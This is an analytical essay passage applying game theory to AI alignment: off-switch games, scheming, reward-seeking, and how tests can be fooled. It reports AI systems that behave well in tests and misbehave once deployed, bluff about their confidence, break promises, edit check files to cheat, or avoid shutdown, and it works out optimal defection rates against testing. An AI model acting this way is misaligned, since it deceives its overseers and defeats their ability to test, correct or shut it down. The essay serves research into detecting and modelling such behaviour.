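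In Wolitzky's example, a soft type whose program was seven bits shorter than the tough type's would be 128 times as likely, which is enough to make nearly every agreement possible. In most languages the soft program would probably be longer, since it must include both the tough plan and a schedule for giving in. This is some reason to expect tough types to be more common, but it depends on which languages are considered natural.

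The language matters much less for the firm that wants a reputation for high effort, because each extra bit in the committed type's program lets at most one more customer choose the standard product.

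## What types do game-theoretic models of AI systems assume?

In most of the games so far, a type described how a person or firm would behave. When one player is an AI system, the type may instead describe what the user wants or what the system is in effect trying to achieve. Early models treated the user's objective as uncertain and assumed that the system tries to serve it. Newer models allow for a misaligned system, whose objective conflicts with its users'. Such a system need not have desires in the human sense. It only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically, as Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*.

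### A robot that does not know what its user wants

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the user either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The user's type is the value of the action to her, which only she knows. The robot gets the same payoff as she does and has a prior over her type. They play the game once.

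Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If it waits, a rational user stops it only when the action is harmful, so waiting is worth 9 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the user is rational, waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better when the prior gives some probability to both a useful and a harmful action. As in Levine and Fudenberg's result for patient firms, the prior must include certain possibilities, but their exact probabilities don't matter.

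The probabilities do matter if the user makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 9 − 11e, so the robot should act without asking once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic user, who errs mainly when little is at stake, and find a similar trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the user's reliability. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

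The robot's objective is the same throughout. A robot that got a payoff of 10 from the action regardless of its value to the user would lose by waiting, because she might stop it. The game therefore explains why a system that is trying to help would accept being switched off, but it gives a user no reason to believe that the system is trying to help.

Later versions of the off-switch game mostly change what the players know. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) rewrites the game in Harsanyi's form, with nature drawing the types. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) draw the user's whole utility function from a prior that both players know. The robot learns about it from her choices, such as her choice between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. They too find that the robot will leave its off switch alone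 only if it is uncertain about her utility. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds an explicit shutdown instruction whose value doesn't depend on the task.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the robot information that the user lacks. In some cases, even a robot that assists a perfectly rational user then does best to avoid being switched off, and letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats an observation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a robot with some other way to learn what the user wants may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and only then decide.

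### When the true objective is not in the set

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour. A designer writes a reward function with certain settings in mind. The robot treats it as evidence of what she wants, assuming she is likely to write a function that leads to good results in those settings. Each type is a possible true reward function, and the robot starts with a prior over a given set of them.

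In their example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but she doesn't think of lava. She tests the robot where there is no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava produces the same behaviour as one that ignores it. The robot can't tell which she meant, so its beliefs about lava stay at the prior. If crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward drives straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning, which avoids lava because it might be bad.

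Caution helps only if some reward function in the set penalises lava. If the robot's measurements can't distinguish lava from dirt, every function in the set treats them alike. In a harder version of the experiment, the designer built no lava detector, but the robot reasoned from its raw observations and still avoided the lava. A larger set can therefore cover things the designer did not foresee, as long as it contains a reward function close to what she wants.

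The off-switch game has the same weakness. A robot whose prior excludes harmful actions may be certain that an action is worth 10 when it is really worth −20. If the user ever makes mistakes, this robot prefers not to wait for the user's decision, and it will treat any attempt to stop it as a mistake.

If the true type is left out of the set, more evidence can't correct the omission, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. Beliefs instead tend to settle on whichever included type fits the evidence best. Suppose a firm assumes that a system fails on either 0.1% or 10% of tasks and considers both rates equally likely, but the true rate is 3%. After 6 failures in 200 tasks, the odds are about 1,600 to 1 in favour of 10%, so the firm is nearly certain of a rate more than three times the true one.

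*Epistemic Traps* (2026) studies AI systems whose models of the world leave out the truth in this way. It uses Berk–Nash equilibrium, a steady state in which an agent acts optimally under whichever of its models best fits the data its own actions produce. Misaligned behaviour can be such a steady state, in which case more learning does not remove it. By the paper's standard, a system is guaranteed safe only if every action that could persist under this kind of learning is aligned.

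### Friend or foe

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models an AI system that may itself be misaligned. A hospital must decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital knows what share of patients need treatment, but not which ones.

The hospital can give an AI system one more attribute of each patient, but doesn't know how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. The system reports the relation, and the hospital treats any group whose reported chance of need is at least 1/2. An aligned system reports truthfully, while a misaligned one, which has probability α, gives the most harmful report consistent with the share of patients the hospital already knows need treatment. The hospital decides once.

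Suppose 30% of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 10% of them. At best, all of these patients need treatment and an aligned system says so, which is worth 0.1 per patient in the whole population. At worst, none do and a misaligned system says they all do, which costs 0.1. It can't get the other 90% treated, because at least half of them, or 45% of all patients, would have to need treatment. An attribute that singles out a share q is therefore worth

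(1 − α)q − αq = (1 − 2α)q.

If α is below 1/2, the hospital should single out 30% of patients, the same share that needs treatment. If α is above 1/2, it should give the system no information.

A lie can do more damage when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. Suppose 40% need it and the attribute picks out exactly those patients. A misaligned system can report that none of them need treatment and that two-thirds of the others do, which also comes to 40% of all patients. The hospital then treats the wrong 60%. The hospital can prevent this by singling out just under 20% of patients, because half of the remaining patients would then be just over 40% of the total, more than the known share.

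| Share singled out | Payoff if aligned | Payoff if misaligned | Best choice when α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |

The hospital can do better if it can limit how informative the attribute might be. Suppose again that 30% of patients need treatment, and let α be 1/2. The best attribute could then prove that a patient needs treatment but could never lower the chance of need below about 16%. A misaligned system can no longer direct treatment only to people who don't need it, and the expected payoff rises from 0 to about 0.03 per patient.

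The worst-case payoffs hold for any type of system, because no report that passes the hospital's check can do more harm. The best policy depends more on which types are assumed. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment and repeated decisions to future work, but a simple third type shows what partial alignment could change. Suppose some systems want as many patients treated as possible, whatever their need, and the attribute they use to single out patients is unrelated to need. If 30% of patients need treatment, each patient these systems single out lowers the hospital's payoff by 0.4 on average. If the system is aligned with probability 0.5, fully misaligned with probability 0.2 and of this third type with probability 0.3, the hospital's expected payoff from treating a patient the system singles out is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.18. The hospital should then trust the system, whereas it would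 be indifferent if all systems that weren't aligned were fully misaligned.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) analyzes when a user should delegate to a system when the user is uncertain about its alignment, accuracy and reach (the acts available to it).

### Honesty and ability

When a user delegates more than once, the system has a reputation to protect. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a user who faces two tasks in turn. She can do each task herself or pay a fee to a system that may fail. The system knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one or the other. The user learns how the system performed only if she delegates.

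The system's type has two parts. The system is either honest and always reports the truth, or strategic and reports whatever earns the most in fees. It is also either more or less able, and a more able system has a high chance of success on more tasks. The user's priors about honesty and ability are independent.

Suppose the chance of success is 0.9 on half of all tasks and 0.2 on the rest, and the user prefers to delegate if she thinks the chance is at least 0.6. In the second round, a strategic system has no reputation to protect, so it reports high confidence whenever that would get it the task. If half of all systems are honest, a high report implies a 0.67 chance of success, and she delegates. If only a fifth are honest, the chance is 0.59, and she doesn't delegate, whatever the system reports.

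In the first round, a strategic system that bluffs on a hard task earns a fee but fails 80% of the time. If a failure would lose it the next fee, bluffing every time is worthwhile only if the current fee is worth more to it than 0.8 times the next one. A more patient system bluffs on some hard tasks and not others. But if the user trusts the system enough to forgive a failure, it always bluffs.

Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic systems never report honestly in equilibrium. If the user expected honest reports from them, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so they could bluff without penalty. Strategic systems may also hide that a task is easy by reporting low confidence, but only if the user thinks honest systems are a minority.

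To test the model, Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the system's place and told it its true chance of success. The language model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It bluffed less than the theory predicts, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own chances, the game's incentives increased the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy from about 10 to 19 percentage points. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believes the reports measured in the first experiment would lose 68% of the possible gains from delegation. A user who knew exactly how the system reports could recover less than a third of that loss.

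Changing the priors moves the boundaries between these cases but doesn't restore honesty. Adding an honest but overconfident type could matter more, because the theory assumes that every system knows its own chance of success. The language model was overconfident even outside the game, where its confidence averaged 82% and its accuracy was 73%. An honest but overconfident system might make the same reports as a bluffer. A failure would then be weaker evidence of dishonesty, although the user would still have reason to discount the reports.

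### A misaligned system that imitates an aligned one

A strategic system in the Confidence Game wants fees and has no interest in doing harm. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024), by contrast, models a misaligned system that behaves well in tests so that it can misbehave once deployed. A developer has a prior probability that the system is misaligned, runs some tests, then decides whether to deploy it. An aligned system always behaves well. Once deployed, a misaligned system gets R from misbehaving and −1 from behaving well. It gets 0 if the developer never deploys it.

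If the system remembers earlier tests and the developer can't commit to a policy in advance, testing is useless. There must be some last point at which the developer would deploy, and a misaligned system that gets that far knows it is no longer in a test. It passes every test before then, so a clean record doesn't change the probability that it is misaligned.

Developers can, however, run many copies of a system with identical memories, so that it can't tell a test from real use. A misaligned system must then behave well with the same probability p everywhere. If the developer deploys only after N clean tests, the system chooses p to maximise

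pᴺ[(1 − p)R − p],

the chance of passing times the expected payoff after deployment. The best p is N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). With ten tests and R = 1, p is about 0.45, and the system passes all ten about once in 2,700 attempts. With R = 9, p is about 0.82 and it passes 13% of the time.

Changing the misaligned type's payoffs can also change what the tests achieve. Suppose it gets 10 from misbehaving after deployment and 1 from behaving well, so it would rather behave well than not be used. With nine or more tests, it does best to behave well every time, so the tests prevent the harm without detecting the misaligned type.

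### An illustration: what a clean record means

The following example does not come from the literature. A firm has 100 routine tasks followed by one high-stakes task. It can delegate each task to an AI system or do the task itself for a payoff of 0.

| Task | Firm's payoff if the system behaves well | Firm's payoff if it misbehaves | Misaligned system's gain from misbehaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1 | −1 | 1 |
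| High-stakes | 10 | −50 | 20 |

An aligned system always behaves well, while a misaligned one chooses how to behave and gets a payoff of 0 from behaving well. The firm notices any misbehaviour and never uses that system again.

Suppose first that these are the only two types. The firm delegates the high-stakes task if the probability of misalignment is below 1/6. If the prior is 0.1, a misaligned system is sure to get 20 if it waits, but would get only 1 from misbehaving on a routine task. In every equilibrium, it therefore behaves well 100 times and then misbehaves on the high-stakes task. The clean record leaves the probability of misalignment at 0.1, as would a clean record of 1,000 routine tasks.

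A clean record is more informative when the firm starts out more suspicious. If the prior probability of misalignment is 0.3, a firm that learned nothing would not delegate the high-stakes task, so a misaligned system would have no reason to wait. In equilibrium, a misaligned system misbehaves on some routine task with probability 0.53. A clean record therefore lowers the probability of misalignment to exactly 1/6, and the firm then delegates the high-stakes task 5% of the time. This makes waiting worth 0.05 × 20 = 1, the same as misbehaving on a routine task. Adding more routine tasks would not lower the probability of misalignment after a clean record any further.

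Suppose there is a third type, which misbehaves at random on 2% of tasks of either kind, and a rule requires the firm to stop using a system after any misbehaviour. The random type has about a 13% chance of completing 100 routine tasks without misbehaving. The table compares the firm's beliefs before and after a clean record, where "strategic" means the misaligned type that waits.

| Types the firm considers | Aligned | Strategic | Random | Value of delegating the high-stakes task |
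|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned and strategic | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.10 → 0.10 | – | 4.0 → 4.0 |
| Aligned and random | 0.90 → 0.985 | – | 0.10 → 0.015 | 9.9 → 10.0 |
| All three | 0.60 → 0.81 | 0.10 → 0.14 | 0.30 → 0.05 | 3.6 → 1.8 |

With all three types in the model, the clean record makes the system more likely to be aligned but also more likely to be strategic. It mainly rules out the random type, which would probably have handled the high-stakes task well. The record therefore lowers the value of delegating that task by half. The probability that the system is aligned can't exceed 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, however long the record is, because aligned and strategic systems behave identically on routine tasks.

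Without the firm's rule, a strategic system would have a reason to fail routine tasks on purpose. Only the random type misbehaves on these tasks, so a failure would identify the system as one the firm is happy to use.

A firm that leaves out the strategic type draws the conclusion in the second row. Kovařík and colleagues describe the same mistake in a safety argument for a coding assistant. If a misaligned assistant inserted a vulnerability in 1% of tasks at random, 1,000 clean tests would reduce the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 1 in 23,000. If it can recognise tests and cares only about deployment, 1,000 clean tests leave the probability at 50%. If it can't distinguish tests from real use and gains nothing from behaving well, its best plan is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks. It then passes every test 37% of the time, and a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment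 from 50% to 27%.

The firm in the illustration could learn much more if it did not save the valuable task for last. Suppose that each task in a long run has a 5% chance of being valuable to a misaligned system, and that no valuable task is certain to come later. A strategic system takes the first valuable opportunity. It has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 tasks without meeting one, so a clean record would lower the firm's probability that the system is strategic from 0.1 to less than 0.001.

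## What could justify a set of types for an AI system's objectives?

The firm in the last example misread a clean record because it had left the strategic type off its list. To avoid that mistake, a firm needs a basis for deciding which objectives an AI system might have and how likely each is. Researchers have looked for that basis in the number of possible goals, how training works, and how finished systems behave.

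### Counting goals

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks how likely training is to produce a schemer, a system that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. He compares schemers with three other kinds of system. If training rewards a system for collecting gold coins, the system might pursue gold coins, as its developers intended, or it might pursue the reward itself. It might also pursue round gold things, if coins were the only ones it met.

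All three of these goals are closely tied to what training rewards, but a schemer's goal need not be. A system that wanted as many paperclips as possible over the long run would have a reason to do well in training, and so would one that wanted staples. Far more goals are therefore compatible with being a successful schemer than with being any other kind of successful system. The counting argument is that, other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training rules it out. For goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme, Carlsmith's gut estimate of the probability that training produces a schemer is about 25%.

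The argument assumes that scheming would work, which Carlsmith also doubts. If a schemer's goals drift during training, behaving well doesn't protect them. Someone who stacked bricks for a million years to earn money for a charity, while a machine kept adjusting their brain to make them a better bricklayer, might end up caring about bricks and not about the charity. Training adjusts a schemer in the same way. It also does nothing to preserve the schemer's goal, since a schemer with any other long-term goal would behave identically.

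Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with two four-digit numbers. The number of functions that fit those 992 answers has more than 400 million digits, and a function picked at random from these would get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. Yet trained networks learn to add. An inability to represent the bad functions doesn't explain this, because other researchers deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training on the same data produced a network that was right 98.5% of the time.

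Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. Their example shows that the number of possible outcomes can be a terrible guide to what training produces, but it is much weaker evidence that training avoids schemers. A network that has memorised its training problems fails on new problems of the same kind. A schemer would solve them and would differ from an aligned system only when it had a chance to gain power, so success on new problems isn't evidence against scheming.

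Getting to 0.1% requires evidence that training works against schemers in particular. Belrose and Pope argue that neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue. This is the right kind of evidence, but they only sketch it.

### How the answer depends on the division

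Counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility unless there is a reason to favour some of them. But one can divide up the possibilities in different ways. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose you draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose the chord. It is 1/3 if you choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

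The same thing happens with goals. Suppose that exactly 100 goals would do well in training. Three belong to the kinds of system that Carlsmith contrasts with schemers, one for each kind, and the other 97 are long-term goals that lead to scheming.

| Rule for dividing the probability | Chance of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Equally among the 100 goals | 97% |
| Equally between schemers and all other systems | 50% |
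| Equally among the four kinds of system | 25% |
| By simplicity, if each long-term goal takes 3 more bits to describe than the others | 80% |
| By simplicity, if each long-term goal takes 10 more bits | 3% |

None of these rules uses evidence about AI systems. The firm in the earlier two-type example delegates its high-stakes task if the chance of misalignment is below 1/6. If schemers were its only worry, it would delegate only under the last rule.

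Some defenders of counting say that it was always meant to be weighted by simplicity. In the discussion below Belrose and Pope's essay, one of them points out that counting and simplicity are closely related. Suppose a computer reads a goal from a string of 20 bits. A goal that takes 10 bits to describe leaves the other 10 free, so 1,024 different strings produce it, while only 128 strings produce a goal that takes 13 bits. Someone who counts strings will therefore find simple goals more likely. The arithmetic example doesn't refute this version, because a rule for adding is much simpler than a table of arbitrary answers.

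But it requires a measure of simplicity, and the choice of language raises the same difficulty here as it did for universal priors. It's also unclear that simplicity favors schemers. Carlsmith imagines a model that devotes 1% of its capacity to representing 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes up a millionth of the model, so a schemer saves almost no capacity by having a simpler goal. Any capable system will have to represent what training rewards, and making that its goal may take very little extra capacity. A schemer also has to keep working out why it should behave well for now, which takes additional computation.

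A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* objects that the choice of measure hardly matters, since goals that people would be happy with take up a tiny part of the space on almost any measure not deliberately chosen to favour them. The author replies with an analogy from biology. Only a minute fraction of the possible genomes for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs because they are useful. Training doesn't pick goals at random either, and until we know what it favours, we can't infer much about which goals a system will end up with from how much of the space they take up.

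The counting argument is a fair reason to include schemers in the set, because it shows that many different goals could lead a system to scheme. But it can't establish how probable schemers are, and that probability matters more here than it did for a patient firm selling to short-lived customers, whose guarantee barely depended on the probability of the committed type.

### What training selects

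In reinforcement learning, a model tries out responses, an automatic grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the high scores. We can therefore ask which objectives would lead to high scores, much as a biologist asks which traits help an animal reproduce.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an equation from evolutionary biology for this purpose, the Price equation. In its simplest form, it gives the change in how common a trait is after one round of selection:

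change = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

Suppose a model gives long answers half the time. Long answers earn the reward 60% of the time and short ones 50%, because long answers tend to be more careful. The covariance between being long and earning the reward is 0.025 and the average reward is 0.55, so the share of long answers rises by about 0.045 (0.025/0.55) in one round. After 20 rounds it exceeds 97%, although the grader does not score length. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* finds this pattern in a toy model in which reward depends on the quality of each action. A trait becomes more common if it correlates positively with quality and rarer if it correlates negatively.

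We can apply the same simple rule to objectives. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, an aligned system, a reward-seeker and a competent schemer all get full marks, and training doesn't change their relative odds. If the grader instead rewards the wrong answer on 2% of tasks, an aligned system loses those rewards, while a reward-seeker gives the wrong answers and gets them. The odds of a reward-seeker relative to an aligned system then rise by a factor of 100/98 in each round, or about 7.5 over 100 rounds. The odds of a reward-seeker relative to a schemer still don't change, because a schemer also gives the rewarded answers.

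A modeller can thus use an analysis of selection to learn which types become more likely relative to others, and in this example the analysis gives a reason to take reward-seekers seriously. The prior still determines the relative probabilities of types that earn the same reward.

Selection also works only on behaviour that occurs, so training can't strengthen a way of cheating that a model never tries, however much reward it would have earned. And a system may not have anything as tidy as an objective. Belrose and Pope regard talk of an AI system's goals as a summary of many habits that different situations trigger. If they are right, a type should describe behaviour in a range of situations, and the search for a single underlying goal is misguided. Carlsmith, who takes goals more seriously, also thinks they will probably be messy.

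### Characters from human writing

Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah propose in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that the model thereby learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, people who talk to an AI assistant are dealing with something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

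This suggests a different prior, in which the candidates are characters like those in human writing. Training favours the characters that would plausibly have given the rewarded answers, so a helpful professional gets a lot of weight and one who cares only about paperclips gets very little. Marks and colleagues cite evidence for this view from models' behaviour, generalisation and internal workings. For example, assistants often seem to express frustration when they struggle with a task, although nobody trained them to.

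The account doesn't exclude schemers, since human writing contains plenty of stories about treacherous AI. Marks and colleagues recommend adding more admirable AI characters to the training data, which assumes that the characters already there influence the model. A more serious difficulty is that reinforcement learning may weaken a prior learned from text. The more of it a developer adds, the more chances there are for a strategy that earns rewards to displace the character the model started with.

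### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

More varied training removes some unintended goals. In one experiment, a game-playing system learned to run to the right, because the coin it was meant to collect was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to fix this. But a system that pursues the reward will go to the coin wherever it is, so moving the coin doesn't discourage reward-seeking.

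Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements would let researchers test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support one such argument, that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, however unlikely it is at the start.

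To see roughly why, suppose a strategy's weight grows by 1% in each round in which it earns a reward. Over 1,000 rounds in a single environment, a habit that suits that environment grows as fast as a general strategy of finding out what the grader rewards. If the developer spreads the 1,000 rounds evenly over ten environments, each habit grows in only 100 rounds, while the general strategy grows in all 1,000. The general strategy can then overtake habits that were initially more than 7,000 times as likely.

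The calculation leaves out a lot, including habits that carry over from one environment to the next. A character that is helpful everywhere would also be a general strategy, and would gain from variety as reward-seeking does. So the prediction is a reason to expect general strategies, but it favours reward-seeking over honest helpfulness only to the extent that graders reward something other than what their developers want.

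### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seekers and aligned systems behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models had learned about their graders. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, internal memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred longer loops. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy writes in whichever style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

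The documents have to set two parties against each other because Højmark and colleagues couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please when the documents covered only one. In early trials, they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured the compact style. The model reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style.

They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three choices of programming style, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against European law. This shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets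 of tasks and uncertain on the other two. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed much less change.

In another experiment, on honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete the task. The table shows how often two versions of o3 broke the promise.

| Version | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
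|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it read any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the 87% case. It could be honest, but its honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could succeed by falsifying reports, gave similar results.

This is the most direct evidence so far that training can produce reward-seeking, and it gives a modeller a measured difference between two versions of one system, which counting can't provide. It doesn't distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how much behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader, regardless of whether the system seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

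The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo's training may not have made it a reward-seeker, or the method may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that these two explanations are hard to tell apart on a new model.

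### Finding objectives that researchers have planted

One can test such a method on models whose objectives are known. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target for all three on short programming tasks, but on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

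Højmark and colleagues blame the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and their checks showed that the user-pleasing version had learned its objective least well. They may be right, since training did move that version towards users. But whenever an audit fails to find a planted objective, the audit may be at fault, or the model may never have learned the objective.

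Redwood Research supplied two models for a more independent test. Both had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat by editing the files used to check their programs, but nobody had taught them specifically to please a grader. The average gap in the grader's favour on one style choice rose from 33 percentage points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b sought reward more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

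Even so, the results cover only the objectives that researchers chose to test. Højmark and colleagues note that they planted objectives with a small amount of extra training, which probably creates surface patterns rather than deep preferences. They also compared only four authorities, so a model could be following something else, such as OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

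Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a hidden objective, and an audit that never raises a false alarm finds nothing. If the audit catches 90% of hidden objectives, the probability falls to 1.1%. If it catches 90% of planted objectives but only 30% of those that arise in ordinary training, the probability falls only to 7.2%. To choose between these numbers, the firm needs to know how closely planted objectives resemble natural ones, which is very close to the question the audit was meant to answer.

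### Systems that recognise tests

An audit reveals even less about a system that knows it is being audited. Højmark and colleagues chose to instil beliefs through training partly because a capable model might see a grader's preference in its instructions and suspect a test. In one of their examples, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. In another, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. Judged by their code alone, both models would seem to care about users.

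They picked those examples by hand, so the examples show that this happens but not how often. Some evidence about frequency comes from the models' internals. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so the representation was influencing what the model did.

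How much does this weaken the evidence from good behaviour? Take the coding assistant from Kovařík and colleagues' example, which is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If misaligned, it misbehaves on 1% of tasks. Suppose now that it recognises a given test with probability d, independently each time, and always behaves well when it does. It then passes N tests with probability

(1 − 0.01(1 − d))ᴺ.

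For 1,000 tests, this gives:

| Chance of recognising each test | Chance that a misaligned assistant passes all 1,000 | Probability of misalignment after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

A misaligned assistant that recognises half of its tests is still very likely to fail one of them, but one that recognises 99% will usually pass them all, and the firm will have learned almost nothing. To interpret a clean record, a firm therefore needs an estimate of how often the system recognises tests, and the estimate needs to be most accurate when that rate is high. An aligned system may also notice that it is being tested, so recognition isn't itself a sign of misalignment, but it makes aligned and misaligned systems harder to tell apart.

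### What a set of types should include

None of counting, training or observation yields a complete prior. Together they support some conditions that a set of types should meet, although the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The set should include types whose behaviour depends on what has happened so far or on whether they appear to be in a test. The late version of o3 kept or broke its promise largely according to what it had learned about its grader, and some models change their answers when they detect signs of a test. In theory, leaving these types out can also reverse a conclusion, as it did for the firm with 100 routine tasks. No one has established how much probability to give these types for any system now in use.

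Types should differ in their beliefs as well as their goals. Højmark and colleagues changed behaviour by changing beliefs, and they mention evidence from models' written reasoning that current systems are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present or what it rewards. Suppose one assistant wants to please its users but wrongly thinks they want every check to pass, even by cheating, while another wants only to pass the checks. Both will cheat, but telling them what users really want would correct only the first. Harsanyi's definition of a type covers beliefs as well as payoffs, but most of the models of AI systems described earlier vary only the objective or the system's ability. Giving each type its own beliefs about graders and users is a proposal, and nobody has yet measured how common such mistakes are.

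The modeller must also decide how the types of different systems are related. A firm that hires ten people can treat their characters as roughly independent, but ten copies of one model have the same weights. If each copy has a 10% chance of being misaligned and the chances are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one is misaligned and a one in ten billion chance that they all are. If the copies share a single type, both chances are 10%. Identical copies in situations they can't tell apart are known to behave the same way on average, and the earlier model of testing many copies relies on this. Copies in different situations may behave differently. Højmark and colleagues, for example, treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with context. A reasonable proposal is to draw one type for the whole model and let each copy's actions depend on its circumstances. The types of successive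 models may also need to be linked, since Carlsmith expects the values of two generations of AI systems to resemble each other more than either resembles human values.

A final proposal is that modellers report how their conclusions change with the set of types, which would take little work. It is well established that conclusions do change, as Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem and the table of rules for dividing up goals both show. The firm with the high-stakes task can state how low the probability that its system is strategic must be for it to delegate, and how the value of delegating changes when it adds the type that misbehaves at random. It doesn't need to defend a precise estimate of that probability. Readers who trust Carlsmith's 25% and readers who trust Belrose and Pope's 0.1% can both use that statement, and can see that their disagreement changes the decision.
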